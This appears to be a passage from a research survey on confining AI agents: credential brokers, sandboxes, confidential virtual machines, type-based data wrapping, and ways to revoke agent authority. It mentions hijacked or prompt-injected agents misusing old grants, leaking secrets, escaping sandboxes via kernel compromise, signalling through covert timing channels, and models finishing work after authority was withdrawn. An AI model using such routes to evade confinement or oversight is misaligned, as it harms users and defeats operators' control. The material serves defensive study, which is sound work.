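The broker strips credentials from HTTP responses and also limits how much of a command's output the agent receives. In Jin and colleagues' published example, the limit is 2,048 bytes.

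CapSeal was tested against two setups that give the agent its secret directly. The tests used scripted prompts for a legitimate request, for the credential, and for an action outside the permitted scope. The HTTP key appeared in the agent's output in every trial of both direct setups and in no trial of CapSeal. The CapSeal result was almost certain in advance, because the agent never receives the key.

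The other security results were the same for all three systems. None revealed the SSH key or carried out an unauthorized action. CapSeal's scope checks may well work, but setups without them did equally well on this test. All three systems completed every legitimate request.

CapSeal adds little delay. Over 500 measured trials per protocol, the median HTTP request took 0.309 milliseconds through CapSeal and 0.160 directly. The median SSH command took 7.678 milliseconds through CapSeal and 7.470 directly, excluding connection setup.

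These results depend partly on the operating system, which is outside the broker's control. It must keep the agent's process out of the broker's memory and files, and must identify processes correctly. At a minimum, the agent and the broker should run under different user accounts. Jin and colleagues also discuss moving the broker's secret-handling code into hardware-protected memory, but the prototype does not do this.

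### Closing the paths around the broker

CapSeal cannot stop an agent from bypassing it and opening its own network connection. To prevent that, the operating system has to restrict the agent's process, file access and network access.

OpenShell, an agent runtime from NVIDIA, confines the agent using features of the Linux kernel. It runs the agent under an account without special privileges and uses a filter called seccomp to block dangerous system calls (requests that programs make to the kernel). Landlock limits the agent to listed file paths. A separate network namespace gives the agent its own view of the network, in which the only route leads to a supervising process. The file rules are fixed once the sandbox exists, but an operator can change the network rules while the agent is running.

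Anthropic documents a similar arrangement for Claude Code. The container has no network, so direct connections and address lookups fail. The operator mounts a socket in the container that connects to a proxy on the host. The proxy can check destinations and log traffic.

The kernel enforces these restrictions, so an agent that takes control of it can remove all of them at once and may also reach a supervisor that runs on the same kernel. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that AI laboratories' own agents reached real systems during tests in 2026.

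*Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker already controls the agent's kernel. It puts the agent and the supervisor in separate confidential virtual machines. A virtual machine works like a separate computer with its own kernel, and in a confidential one, the hardware also protects the memory from the physical host's operating system. Airlock uses Arm's version of this technology, the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA).

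The agent's machine has no network or storage device that it can use independently, only a socket device and a file-system device that the supervising machine serves. Trusted firmware below the two kernels reserves a region of memory for traffic between the machines and prevents the agent's machine from sharing memory with the host. Once the firmware has accepted these rules, nobody can change them while the machines run.

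When the agent opens a web connection, a small process next to it intercepts the call and forwards it to the supervisor. OpenShell calls this process a broker, but it is untrusted, and the supervisor does the work of a capability broker. The supervisor checks the destination and the HTTP method against the policy and opens the connection itself. The agent has only a fake credential, which the supervisor replaces with the real one in requests to approved destinations.

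A monitor in the supervising machine allows or denies each file request. Its rules cover everything on the agent's machine, whereas OpenShell's usual Landlock rules apply inside the sandbox. An attacker who has taken over the agent's machine can forge any request, but each one still has to pass the monitor's policy.

The supervising machine also sends its log to an append-only ledger outside the device. A new HTTPS connection cannot open until the ledger has recorded it, so an attacker who later takes over the supervising machine as well cannot erase the record of that connection. File accesses do not wait for the ledger, so such an attacker could destroy the last few seconds of file-access records.

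Airlock's users have to trust the processor, the firmware and everything in the supervising machine, including a complete Linux kernel. That is far from a reference monitor small enough to analyse in full. Abdollahi and colleagues rely instead on the narrow interface through which the agent could attack the supervising machine. An outside party can use attestation, a signed measurement from the platform, to check which software the machines started with, but not whether an attacker has compromised it since.

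The guarantees exclude physical attacks, denial of service and misuse of permitted services. An agent that cooperates with a hostile host could also signal to it through timing, or through the few hardware accesses the host still handles. A service might also send the real credential back, for example by echoing request headers. CapSeal's redaction should catch a plain copy, but Jin and colleagues do not report testing it with such a service.

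No commercial processor supported CCA when Abdollahi and colleagues did this work, so they measured speed on a development board that emulates CCA in software. They gave the OpenClaw agent 12 benchmark tasks, six times each. The average time per task rose from 85.7 seconds with OpenShell in one confidential machine to 91.4 seconds with Airlock, which uses two, a 7 percent increase. Adding the ledger raised the average to 95.0 seconds.

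Local work took 33 percent longer, but model calls took up over 70 percent of the total time, so users would notice much less of a slowdown. Socket throughput between agent and supervisor fell by 51 to 70 percent, which could matter for an agent that moves a lot of data. Most file operations slowed by no more than 14 percent, but small writes that had to reach the disk before the program continued took 2.5 times as long.

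The comparison system already had a sandbox and a supervisor, so the 7 percent slowdown comes from moving the supervisor to its own machine. This figure is rough because the agent took a different number of steps from run to run. On disk-heavy tasks Airlock was 4 percent faster, apparently because the agent took fewer steps. Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agent's answers were correct. They argue for the security properties from the design and do not report any attacks on the prototype.

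Airlock also cannot control copies of a key on other machines, which remain usable unless the target system accepts calls only from the broker. Nor would it have protected the customer records in the invoicing example. NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any destination the network policy allows.

### Lampson's customer and the bill

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) considers a customer who gives private data to a service that someone else wrote. Access controls can keep the service away from the customer's other data, but they don't stop it from sending its owner the data it legitimately received. Such a leak usually leaves no sign, whereas a service that does its job badly gives the customer wrong results as evidence.

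Lampson lists ways in which the data could get out and sorts them into three kinds of channel:

- Storage channels are places where the service can write and its owner can read. A file is the obvious case, but the lock that shows whether a file is open will also do, because the service can open and close the file to signal one bit at a time.
- Legitimate channels are outputs that the service is supposed to produce. Lampson's example is the bill, whose amount could encode a few bits of the customer's data.
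- Covert channels are not meant to carry information at all. The service could vary how heavily it uses the machine, for instance, and another program could measure the effect.

Lampson then looks for rules that would prevent the leaks. A confined program must not remember anything from one call to the next. If it also made no calls to other programs, it could not leak, but Lampson regards this as impractical. He instead requires the customer to trust each program that the confined program calls or confine that program too.

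Lampson's "A Note on the Confinement Problem" proposes masking for legitimate and covert channels, where the customer determines what goes into each channel. The system has to enforce the customer's choice, even if that slows the program down. If the overhead is too high, the customer can accept some leakage and limit how much data the channel can carry.

These rules apply well to agents. In the invoicing example, the agent is the service and the cloud model is a program it calls. The company has not confined that model and has no reason to trust it with customer records. An agent that saves notes between sessions breaks the rule about memory. Emails and web requests are legitimate channels that can carry far more data than a bill. To mask them fully, the user would have to decide the text of each message in advance, which would leave little reason to have an agent write it.

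### Types that keep data in

Odersky and colleagues apply restrictions of this kind inside the programs that an agent writes. In their system, TACIT, the agent writes short Scala 3 programs instead of calling tools one by one, and sends them to a server that compiles and runs them. If a program breaks the rules on data, the compiler rejects it before any of it runs.

In TACIT, capabilities are ordinary program values, such as a file handle or permission to use the network. Capture checking, an experimental Scala feature, records in each value's type which capabilities that value can use. A function that takes text, returns text and uses the file handle `f` has the type `String ->{f} String`. A function that uses no capability has the type `String -> String` and is called pure. A pure function can compute a result, but it cannot write the result to a file or send it anywhere.

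The program receives confidential files in a wrapper called `Classified`, which it cannot open. It can only hand the wrapper a pure function through a method called `map`. The method applies the function to the content and wraps the result again. Suppose `records` is the wrapped customer file and `out` is an ordinary output file:

```
records.map(text => text.length)                       // accepted
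records.map(text => { out.write(text); text.length })  // rejected
```

The first line counts the characters in the file, and even the count stays in a wrapper. The compiler rejects the second line because the function uses `out`.

Finding the rounding error still requires reading the records. TACIT treats the cloud model as untrusted, so it provides a second, trusted model that runs locally. The agent's program can send the wrapped records and a question to the local model, which returns a wrapped answer. When the program prints the answer, the user's terminal shows the text, but the cloud model directing the work receives only `Classified(****)`.

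Further rules protect the wrapper. Agent code may not use type casts or reflection, which could hide a capability from the compiler. A program gets access to a directory only within a block of code, and the compiler rejects code that would carry that access outside it. Error messages could also leak data, so the runtime turns errors into ordinary values that the program can wrap.

Lampson's rule about memory applies to the local model. If the model kept its inputs, a later request could retrieve what an earlier one had supplied. The types cannot prevent this, so the operator has to ensure that the model does not retain them. Covert channels also remain open. A pure function could leak data one bit at a time by running longer for one value than for another, a problem Odersky and colleagues leave aside. The type system does not cover external commands such as `git`, which are restricted only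 by a list of permitted commands.

Tran-Truong and colleagues' proof about harmless and harmful comments that look the same to a monitor still applies to TACIT. In their code-review task, TACIT would presumably keep every comment wrapped, harmless or not, until someone with permission unwrapped it. This would stop the leak, but a person would have to read the comments.

Users also have to trust the compiler, the runtime, the local model and about 1,000 lines of library code. Computer-checked proofs exist for the basic type system, but Odersky and colleagues acknowledge that the restricted version of Scala that agents must use still needs its own proof.

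### The cost in completed tasks

To test for leaks, Odersky and colleagues built a small software project with a directory of API keys, a database and confidential documents. They paired each of 12 legitimate tasks with 10 prompt injections. In another 11 tasks, the user asked for secrets outright or under a pretext. They ran these 131 trials on two models, with and without the `Classified` wrapper.

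With the wrapper, no secret appeared in either model's output. Without it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked secrets in 2 trials and MiniMax M2.5 in 11. The injections caused only 3 of these 13 leaks, so nearly all of the injection trials would have been safe without the wrapper. The tasks in which the user asked for the secrets are better evidence that the wrapper works, because MiniMax leaked them in 8 of 11 trials without it.

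The wrapper did not reduce the number of completed tasks. Under injection, Sonnet completed 99.2 percent of tasks with the wrapper and 83.3 percent without it, while MiniMax completed 90.0 percent with it and 88.3 percent without it. Odersky and colleagues suggest that Sonnet completed fewer tasks without the wrapper because it often ran out of time or stopped to warn the user about an injection it had noticed, so the wrapper probably did not make Sonnet more capable.

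They also tested whether writing Scala makes agents less effective. In simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, three models' completion rates were 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher with Scala than with ordinary tool calls. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax solved 41.7 percent with Scala and 43.3 percent without, a difference of five issues. These results are encouraging because the language feature is probably rare in most models' training data. But the customer-service interfaces shown in the paper return ordinary, unwrapped data, so the tests measure the effect of writing Scala more than the effect of restricting where data can go.

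The AgentDojo results are less favourable. Odersky and colleagues compared TACIT with published figures for CaMeL, an earlier system that runs the agent's plan in a special interpreter and tracks at run time where each piece of data came from. The table gives the share of user tasks each system completed.

| AgentDojo setting | Gemini 2.5 Pro: CaMeL / TACIT | o4-mini-high: CaMeL / TACIT |
|---|---|---|
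| Banking | 52.8% / 56.9% | 62.5% / 59.0% |
| Office work | 53.8% / 50.5% | 81.4% / 52.9% |
| Slack | 48.6% / 40.0% | 68.6% / 47.6% |
| Travel | 1.4% / 64.3% | 74.3% / 68.6% |

Odersky and colleagues call these rates comparable, which is fair for banking. With o4-mini-high, however, TACIT's completion rate was about 29 percentage points lower on the office tasks and 21 points lower on the Slack tasks. The comparison has no unprotected run, so it does not show how much either system reduced task completion.

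The benchmark counted one successful attack against each system. In TACIT's case, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted a planted review that recommended another. The policy allowed public reviews to reach the user, so this was not a failure of the type system.

### Judging confinement complete

An operator can check each guarantee by looking for a specific failure. The marked keys and documents in the table below are harmless stand-ins that a tester can recognise wherever they appear.

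| Guarantee | Condition | Observation that shows it has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Credential | The agent's environment contains no usable secret | A marked key turns up in the agent's memory, files, environment variables, prompts or logs |
| Credential | Responses do not return the secret | A test service echoes its request headers, and the key reaches the agent, plain or encoded |
| Credential | A handle works only in its own session, and each request works only once | The broker carries out a repeated request or accepts a handle from another session |
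| Effect | The broker is the only way out | With the broker switched off, an outside listener still receives traffic from the agent's environment, or a file outside it changes |
| Effect | Every program that the agent can call is either confined or on a list of trusted programs | A permitted command or helper agent opens a connection that the broker does not see |
| Effect | The checks survive the loss of the agent's kernel | A tester with full control of the agent's machine gets a forbidden request through, or makes one without leaving a log entry |
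| Data | Confidential data leaves only after an approved release | Content from a marked document appears in an email, a web request or a cloud model's input without approval |
| Data | Nothing confidential carries over between tasks | An agent in a new session can answer questions about a marked document from an earlier one |
| Data | Covert channels have a known limit | An observer recovers marked data from the timing, size or number of requests faster than the limit allows |
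| All three | The running configuration is the one that somebody reviewed | A comparison before the run finds a difference |

A system whose sandbox relies on the agent's own kernel cannot meet the condition about compromise of that kernel. An operator may accept this for an agent with little to steal, but should decide so in advance. Comparing the configurations takes little enough effort to repeat before every run. Anthropic asks outside organizations that test its models for hacking skills to make this comparison before each evaluation and to keep API keys outside the test environment.

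Finding no failure is stronger evidence for some conditions than for others. A tester can search for an exact key or check whether a listener received traffic. A confidential document is harder to trace, because a model can paraphrase it or spread it over several messages that each look harmless. TACIT's compiler avoids this problem for data in a wrapper, because it blocks the flow regardless of the wording. It does not protect a confidential file that nobody marked as classified, and the customer records in the invoicing example, left over from an old test, could easily have been such a file.

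## Revoking authority already granted

Suppose the user in Los Angeles calls off the Paris trip ten minutes after giving Atlas the job. Atlas's token has fifty minutes left. The token doesn't let Atlas pay for anything, but if Atlas has missed the cancellation or is following an attacker's instructions, it can keep placing holds in the user's name. Confinement doesn't prevent this, because each request goes through the broker and matches a valid grant. Somebody has to withdraw the grant, and the withdrawal has to reach whichever component checks the next request.

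### The clock and the task

The simplest way to end a grant is to give it an expiry time. The verifier compares the time in the token with its own clock, so nobody has to send a message. But the issuer has to guess how long the task will take. If the guess is too long, the authority lasts after it is needed, as Atlas's does. If it is too short, the agent stops halfway through, and the operator will be tempted to issue longer-lived tokens next time.

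Login sessions for people have the same weakness, but people send requests more slowly than agents. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) compares how many requests can get through in the minute before a revoked credential expires. A person making one request a second gets 60 through, an agent making 100 a second gets 6,000, and an agent running at the scale of a large cloud service gets 600,000.

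### Other ways to take a grant back

An issuer can publish a list of revoked credentials for verifiers to download, but their copy is only as current as the last download. *zk-X509* (2026), a design for proving identity on a blockchain with ordinary certificates, gives the usual update period as 24 hours, and up to 72 for some Korean certificate authorities. In that design the certificate holder supplies the list, so someone with a revoked certificate can deliberately present a copy from before the revocation. A verifier can avoid stale lists by asking the issuer about each credential at the moment of use. Dantuluri and Sundi's broker can do this with little overhead because it is both issuer and verifier.

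David Redell described a different method in his 1974 doctoral thesis on operating systems. The issuer creates a forwarder, a small object that passes requests on to a file, and hands out a capability for the forwarder instead of the file. All copies of this capability lead to the same forwarder, so they all stop working when the issuer cuts the forwarder's link to the file. The issuer doesn't need to know who had a copy. CapSeal's handles are similarly indirect, since they lead to the broker and not to the secret.

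Cancelling Atlas's grant should also stop Skyway. DelegateGuard does this by checking every ancestor of a grant, which is easy when one monitor keeps all the records. When the agents belong to different organisations, notice of the cancellation has to reach each organisation. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes an existing scheme, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials, in which a parent must regularly prove that it is still active. If the proofs stop, its descendants lose their authority after a bounded delay, called the zombie window.

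A cascade can also revoke too much. Skyway may be working for a second user, whose grant is still valid. *VERA* (2026) therefore revokes only the agents that lose their last valid chain of delegation when the grant is withdrawn. This rule assumes one valid chain is enough, so an organisation that requires approval from all of an agent's principals would need a different rule.

Even where one chain is enough, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, point out that an agent allowed to keep running could use the second user's authority to finish the first user's cancelled work. They allow a piece of work to continue only after a new decision that the remaining authority alone covers that exact operation.

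A revocation epoch is a counter that trusted components share. In the system from He and Yu, the admission service writes the current value into each certificate. To revoke every outstanding certificate, an operator raises the counter, and the broker rejects any certificate with a lower value. The operator doesn't need to know which certificates exist, which is useful just after someone discovers a break-in. But honest agents lose their certificates too, and all of them apply for new ones at once. Zhu and Wang keep a separate counter for each root of authority, such as one user's grant for one task, so revoking that grant doesn't affect anyone else's agents.

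Parakhin prefers to limit the number of calls. A token is good for *n* calls, after which its holder must ask the issuer for a new one, and the issuer can refuse.

The methods behave differently in a network partition, when the machines keep running but some of them can't reach each other.

| Method | What it costs | How fast it acts | In a partition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry | Regular renewal | When the time runs out | The token works until it expires, and then the holder can't renew it |
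| Revocation list | Distributing a list that grows | At the next download | The verifier relies on its last copy |
| Online check | A lookup on every call | At the next call | The verifier gets no answer and must refuse or guess |
| Forwarder | An extra step on every call | As soon as the issuer reaches the forwarder | A holder cut off from the forwarder loses access; an issuer cut off from it can't revoke |
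| Cascade | A record of every delegation | At the next call if one broker has all the records, otherwise when the news reaches each descendant | Descendants out of reach keep their authority until a heartbeat or expiry stops them |
| Revocation epoch | One comparison per call, and new certificates for everyone affected | When each broker learns the new value | A broker with the old value accepts revoked certificates until its copy lapses |
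| Call budget | A renewal every *n* calls | After at most *n* calls | The holder can use its remaining calls but can't get more |

These methods combine well. Atlas's token could expire after an hour, carry an epoch and allow fifty calls, and it would stop working as soon as any one of these limits took effect.

### How many calls get through

Amazon's cloud issues temporary credentials that last at least 900 seconds. Suppose an operator revokes an agent's grant 60 seconds after the cloud issues the agent a 900-second credential. If the cloud checks only the expiry time, the credential keeps working for another 840 seconds. At two calls a second, the agent can make 1,680 more calls.

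Suppose the agent must send each call to a broker that checks it against revocation state at most five seconds old, which is how He and Yu configured their execution broker. After a revocation, the agent can make up to about ten more calls, or about five on average if the revocation falls at a random point between two updates.

| What stops the agent | Longest delay | Calls at 2 a second | Calls at 100 a second |
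|---|---|---|---|
| A revocation list updated daily | 24 hours | 172,800 | 8,640,000 |
| Expiry of the 900-second credential | 840 seconds | 1,680 | 84,000 |
| A broker with five-second-old state | 5 seconds | 10 | 500 |
| A budget of 50 calls | Until the calls run out | 50 | 50 |

For a slow agent, the broker is stricter than the call budget. Above ten calls a second, the budget is stricter.

He and Yu's broker still needs a 900-second credential of its own to call Amazon, and raising the epoch doesn't cancel it. Anyone who stole that credential from the broker could use it until it expired, within the limits the cloud account sets for the session.

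Parakhin, a data engineer at the identity company Okta, simulated four of these methods. In one scenario, an agent made 100 calls per tick, the simulator's unit of time, and lost its authority at the start. It made 6,000 further calls with a 60-tick expiry, 2,400 with a check every 23 ticks, 500 when the issuer broadcast the revocation and the message took five ticks to arrive, and 50 with a 50-call budget.

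Parakhin presents these results as exact confirmation of the formulas, but the simulated agent makes 100 calls in every tick, so the simulation could reveal little new. One of the matches also depends on changing the network delay. The formula for periodic checks adds this delay to the interval between checks. It gives 2,800 calls with the scenario's delay of five ticks, but the paper uses a delay of one tick to get 2,400.

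The call budget may add more overhead than Parakhin's estimate of 2 percent, which is the share of calls that need a renewal. The estimate assumes that a renewal takes one tick. An agent that makes its 50 calls in half a tick and then waits a whole tick for a renewal would run at a third of its normal speed.

With slower agents, the budget lost its advantage. In a banking scenario with ten agents and a delegation chain three levels deep, a 60-call budget let through 32.3 unauthorised calls on average, compared with 29.9 for a 120-tick expiry and 14.9 for a broadcast. Each agent in the chain had its own budget, so the limits added up. Parakhin also acknowledges that a budget limits the number of calls and not the harm they do, since a hijacked agent can make the most harmful calls first.

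### Closing a grant when its purpose ends

All of these methods require someone to notice that a grant should end. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents PORTICO, a system that automates this by tying each temporary grant to events in the task. PORTICO sits between a coding agent's model and its tools. The paper's title refers to permission that an agent still has after the reason for it has gone.

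Someone first writes a task contract. In the paper's main example, the agent has to carry a new timeout setting from a program's API file into its serialization file, which converts data for storage or transmission. A compiler combines the contract with a catalogue that records which resource each tool call touches and what it does there. The result has four parts:

- The initial permissions let the agent edit the API file and its test, and run that test.
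- A grant rule lets it ask for the serialization file when it gets that far.
- A closing rule ends this grant when the tests pass, the subgoal is complete or the phase of work ends.
- Global prohibitions, which no grant can override, keep it off the network and away from the project's list of dependencies.

When the agent requests the serialization file, PORTICO finds the matching rule and creates handles for reading and writing it. They appear among the model's tools at its next turn. Each handle belongs to one grant and stops working when that grant closes. Once the tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles before the model's next turn. An old handle may remain in the model's context, but PORTICO rejects any call that uses it.

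PORTICO accepts events based on their source. A test result counts only if the monitor launched the test. Only the orchestrator, the software that runs the workflow, can report that a subgoal or phase has ended. A person can revoke a grant through an authenticated interface. If the model writes that the subgoal is complete, PORTICO logs the claim but doesn't act on it. The model also can't reopen a closed grant by asking again, because that requires a new trusted event. A hijacked agent could presumably delay a grant's closure by leaving a test broken, so a contract should probably include an event that the agent can't delay, such as a time limit on the phase.

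To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a comparison system that made the same grants at the same moments but never closed them. In ten runs with the open model Qwen3-Coder 30B, the agent tried to reread a file after the grant had ended. Both systems completed the task every time, but PORTICO refused all ten rereads while the comparison system allowed them. In six more cases with the same model, the agent was told to reuse an old handle to write a file, alter the version-control data or contact a network host. PORTICO blocked all six attempts, and the comparison system carried them out.

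These results follow almost directly from the design, since a system that never revokes has no old handles to refuse. The effect of revocation on task completion was less predictable. In one set of runs on real software projects, PORTICO completed 31 of 42 tasks, and a version without revocation completed all 42. Some contracts had closed a grant too early or provided no way to reopen it, and some models didn't request a new one. Santos-Grueiro considers an unfinished task the safer failure because someone will see it. That is reasonable, but an operator who loses a quarter of the tasks may well turn revocation off.

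In the main test on real projects, all six setups, including the one that gave the agent full access, completed all 14 tasks without a forbidden action. So the benefit depends on how often something tempts or tricks an agent into misusing an old grant, which the tests weren't designed to estimate. Santos-Grueiro also didn't measure how long it takes to write a contract.

Hiding old permissions from the model seems to matter less than checking them at execution. In a variant that showed the model every possible action, PORTICO's checks still blocked every forbidden one. The model proposed more forbidden actions in one group of tasks (84 compared with 67) but fewer in another (39 compared with 48).

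### Calls in flight and work already accepted

PORTICO's test setup handles one request at a time. In a system where requests overlap, a grant can close after the monitor approves a call but before the call takes effect. Santos-Grueiro says that such a system must either put the two events in a definite order or check the handle again immediately before the effect.

The same problem has appeared in products people use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval had never covered what the agent went on to do. In the other five, the approval stayed in effect after the facts it depended on had changed.

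The remedy in that paper is to check authority at commit, when the service makes the change. In one indivisible step, the service verifies that the grant is still valid and covers this exact change, then makes the change, so nothing can happen between the check and the change.

Telling the model that authority has been withdrawn is less reliable. Santos-Grueiro told five models the authorisation rule and then changed the authority during the task. Timely notice prevented nearly all unauthorised effects with GPT, Fable and Sonnet, but fewer with Qwen and Gemma. Without notice, all five mostly completed the task anyway, even when they could have discovered the change by checking.

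A check at commit covers services that act immediately, but some services accept a job and finish it later. Zhu and Wang describe an agent that leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with a provider. The operator cancels the task, revokes the token and sees the agent's process exit. All three reports of success are true, but a remote worker can still pick up the message and turn the reservation into a purchase.

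The protocol starts by retiring the epoch for the cancelled authority, so nobody can issue new grants under it. Each service then installs a fence, a recorded point after which it refuses anything that depends on the old epoch. The service also supplies a signed receipt for each relevant request it accepted before the fence. Finally, a coordinator accounts for every message between services, because both the sender and the receiver can look idle while a job is in transit.

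The protocol must have all of this evidence before it reports that the old authority can cause no further effects. If it finds live work, it reports that work, and if evidence is missing, the result is indeterminate. A timeout never counts as success. The result will also be indeterminate for a service that has no fence, no expiry and no way to query its state, and many existing web services probably lack all three.

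Zhu and Wang tested revocation on simulated services. Three runs that only cancelled the task or retired the epoch let a scheduled effect through. Four runs with fences blocked it, including one after a restart. The suite is small, but it shows that raising an epoch isn't enough if a service can finish old work without checking the epoch.

### A crash in the middle of a call

When the user cancels the Paris trip, the broker may have just sent Skyway's request for seats to the airline. If the broker then crashes, it will have no record after restarting of whether the airline received the request. Sending the request again could book the seats twice, and would use authority that ended with the cancellation.

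Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, describes a runtime for long-lived agents that handles outside calls in three stages:

1. Prepare. In one database transaction, the runtime checks the agent's authority, reserves any permission with a limited number of uses, and records what it is about to do.
2. Dispatch. Immediately before contacting the service, it checks the authority again, along with anything else that may have changed, such as the identity of the service or the state of the target. A revocation that arrived after the first stage takes effect here.
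3. Settle. It records the call as committed, failed or unknown, and uses up the reserved permission unless it can prove that it never sent the call.

After a crash, the runtime checks its records before letting any agent continue. If a record shows that the runtime prepared a call but certainly never sent it, the runtime abandons the call and restores the permission. If it may have sent the call, the outcome stays unknown, the permission counts as used, and the runtime doesn't repeat the call. A missing reply doesn't show that the service failed to act, because the connection may have dropped after it acted.

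Some services keep receipts that a client can look up. If the operator has installed a routine for this, the runtime can check the receipt and correct its own record, which Zhang calls reconciliation. Otherwise, the task waits for a person.

Restarting an agent could also bring back revoked permissions, since its saved state includes the permissions it had when the state was saved. When Agent libOS starts a new agent from a saved state, it compares those permissions with the current ones and drops any revoked since then.

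Zhang tested the recovery by crashing the program at six points in this sequence while a separate ledger recorded the calls the service received. In all six cases, the service received the call at most once. However, the ledger was part of the test, so the result depends on the service reporting accurately and completely. Zhang states that the runtime can't guarantee that an outside action happens exactly once.

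Agent libOS doesn't undo effects that have already happened, either. Zhang treats any compensating action as a new operation that needs its own authority. In the Paris trip, if the airline has already placed the hold, someone has to release it, but an operator who has revoked everything has also revoked the permission to do that. A sensible design would keep a narrow grant for releasing holds, or give the job to a person. Information is even harder to recover. Parakhin notes that an agent that has read 50 records still has them in its context after it loses access.

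### When the broker cannot find out

During a network partition, the broker may be unable to check whether a grant is still valid. It can then fail closed by refusing the call, or fail open by relying on the last status it received.

He and Yu's broker fails closed for high-consequence operations. If it can't reach the revocation service, its stored epoch lapses after five seconds, and it then treats every certificate as revoked. Otherwise, an attacker with a revoked certificate could keep using it by cutting the broker's connection. The drawback is that anyone who cuts the connection, or an ordinary outage, stops every agent behind the broker, which may include an agent that repairs networks. He and Yu leave such emergencies to people with separately controlled accounts.

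Parakhin comes closest to defending the opposite choice, suggesting simple expiry for bulk updates to customer records and periodic checks for analytics. With expiry, work continues through a network partition until the token runs out. An operator who relies on expiry alone has therefore chosen, perhaps without noticing, to fail open for the life of the token.

For financial operations, Parakhin recommends broadcasting a revocation to every agent immediately. This is a strange choice for a network partition because, by Parakhin's own account, one offline agent can make the broadcast hang or fail open. It would be safer to issue a grant for a single payment and have the service check it at commit, refusing the payment if it can't complete the check.

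Whether an agent's actions should fail open or closed during an outage depends mostly on whether anyone can undo a wrong action and how much harm a refused one does. An agent that reformats files in a private copy of a project can reasonably continue, within a limit on time or calls, because the owner can discard the copy. Changes to customer records are riskier, but a short limit and a complete log would let someone reverse them. Payments, deletions, firewall changes and messages to outsiders should fail closed. So should reading confidential data, even though it changes nothing, because nobody can undo a disclosure.

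Failing to take some actions can cause harm, as when a hospital depends on a failed server that needs restarting. The operator could issue a grant in advance that works without a connection and allows one restart of that server. The agent might then restart the server after someone has revoked its authority, but only once.

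## Evidence for an admission decision, and how much is enough

Anyone who prepares an offline grant that lets an agent restart a hospital's server has to decide before the outage whether the agent will use it properly. That decision needs evidence, as do decisions to connect a new tool server, install a skill from a public registry, or stop asking a person to approve some routine action.

Evidence can be genuine and still not apply to the case at hand. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, describes a trading agent that passed its evaluation under certain assumptions about volatility and liquidity. If a severe disruption breaks those assumptions, the results are still authentic but no longer justify letting the agent trade alone, even though its model, tools and credentials haven't changed. Shajari's system would then lower the agent's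 limits or require human approval. Shajari has tested the system only in trading, with a simulated broker, but whether evidence is genuine and whether it still applies are separate questions for every kind of evidence in the table below.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open | When it stops applying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and clearance | A signer the operator trusts has vouched for this server | How the server behaves | The signer's key expires or leaks, or the server changes its tools |
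| Registry scan | Particular scanners did or didn't find warning signs in the published files | Whether this operator permits what the skill does | The publisher releases a new version |
| Static analysis | The code or instructions contain certain patterns | Which commands will run, and with what arguments | The code changes, or the agent departs from the instructions |
| Tests | The system behaved correctly in the cases that somebody tried | All other cases | The model, the tool or its surroundings change |
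| Track record | Reviewers approved a number of similar actions | Mistakes the reviewers missed | The new work differs from the old |
| Live telemetry | What the monitored parts of the system are doing now | Everything outside the monitoring | A monitored part stops reporting |

### A server's clearance and its tools

An MCP client normally learns what tools a server has from the server itself and offers all of them to the model. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, adds a check before the first call. The server publishes a clearance assertion, a short signed document that gives its identity and the level of sensitive data it may handle. The host, which is the program that connects the agent to the server, admits the server only if all eight of these conditions hold:

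1. The document declares that it describes an MCP server.
2. It has a signature and names the signing key.
3. The key is in the operator's trust root, a list of keys that nobody can change after startup.
4. The key has not expired.
5. The operator allows this key to vouch for the level claimed.
6. The signature matches the document.
7. The level is at least as high as the task requires.
8. If the document lists web addresses, the server is at one of them.

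A server that passes has the backing of a signer the operator trusts. None of the conditions shows how carefully the signer examined it.

Admitting a server doesn't authorize its tools. The operator writes a closed list of permitted tools for each server, and the host refuses any other tool before anything reaches the network. In Metere's main example, an agent connected to Gmail may list labels, search messages and create drafts. If a prompt injection leads it to request a tool that deletes everything, the host refuses, even if the server advertises that tool. However, the list contains only tool names, so an agent that may create drafts can address them to anyone. Mellafe Zuvic found the same gap in agent frameworks.

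The Gmail connection doesn't use the eight conditions, because Google publishes no clearance assertion. The host relies instead on a signed extension, supplied with Metere's software, that registers the Gmail address and its permitted tools. Metere reports that public MCP servers in general don't publish such assertions yet and proposes a standard to encourage them. For now, an operator who wants this evidence will probably have to produce it. In the open edition of the software, a failed check only produces a warning, and the host may still proceed.

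Metere, who works for the company that ships the system, had a small language model generate attempts to get past the checks. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged assertions. This is weaker evidence than the totals suggest, because an exact comparison rejects any name that isn't on the list, and the model had no signing key. A much smaller set of adversarial tests was more useful because it showed that an earlier version would accept a valid assertion from the wrong address, which is why the eighth condition exists.

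An admitted server can still misbehave within its permitted tools. It can also change what a tool does after admission while keeping the same name and identity. Metere leaves detecting such changes to a separate monitor, and the design has no way to revoke an individual assertion.

### Three scanners that rarely agree

ClawHub is the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent. According to OpenClaw, three scanners check every new skill version before it is published. VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines, a static analyser searches for risky patterns, and NVIDIA's SkillSpector assesses whether the instructions request too much authority or hide what they do. A language model then uses these results and the skill's origin and history to rate the version clean, suspicious or malicious.

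*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared the three scanners on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, but 81.9 percent of these were flagged by only one scanner, and only 468 were flagged by all three. For any two scanners, both flagged at most 10.4 percent of the skills that either flagged.

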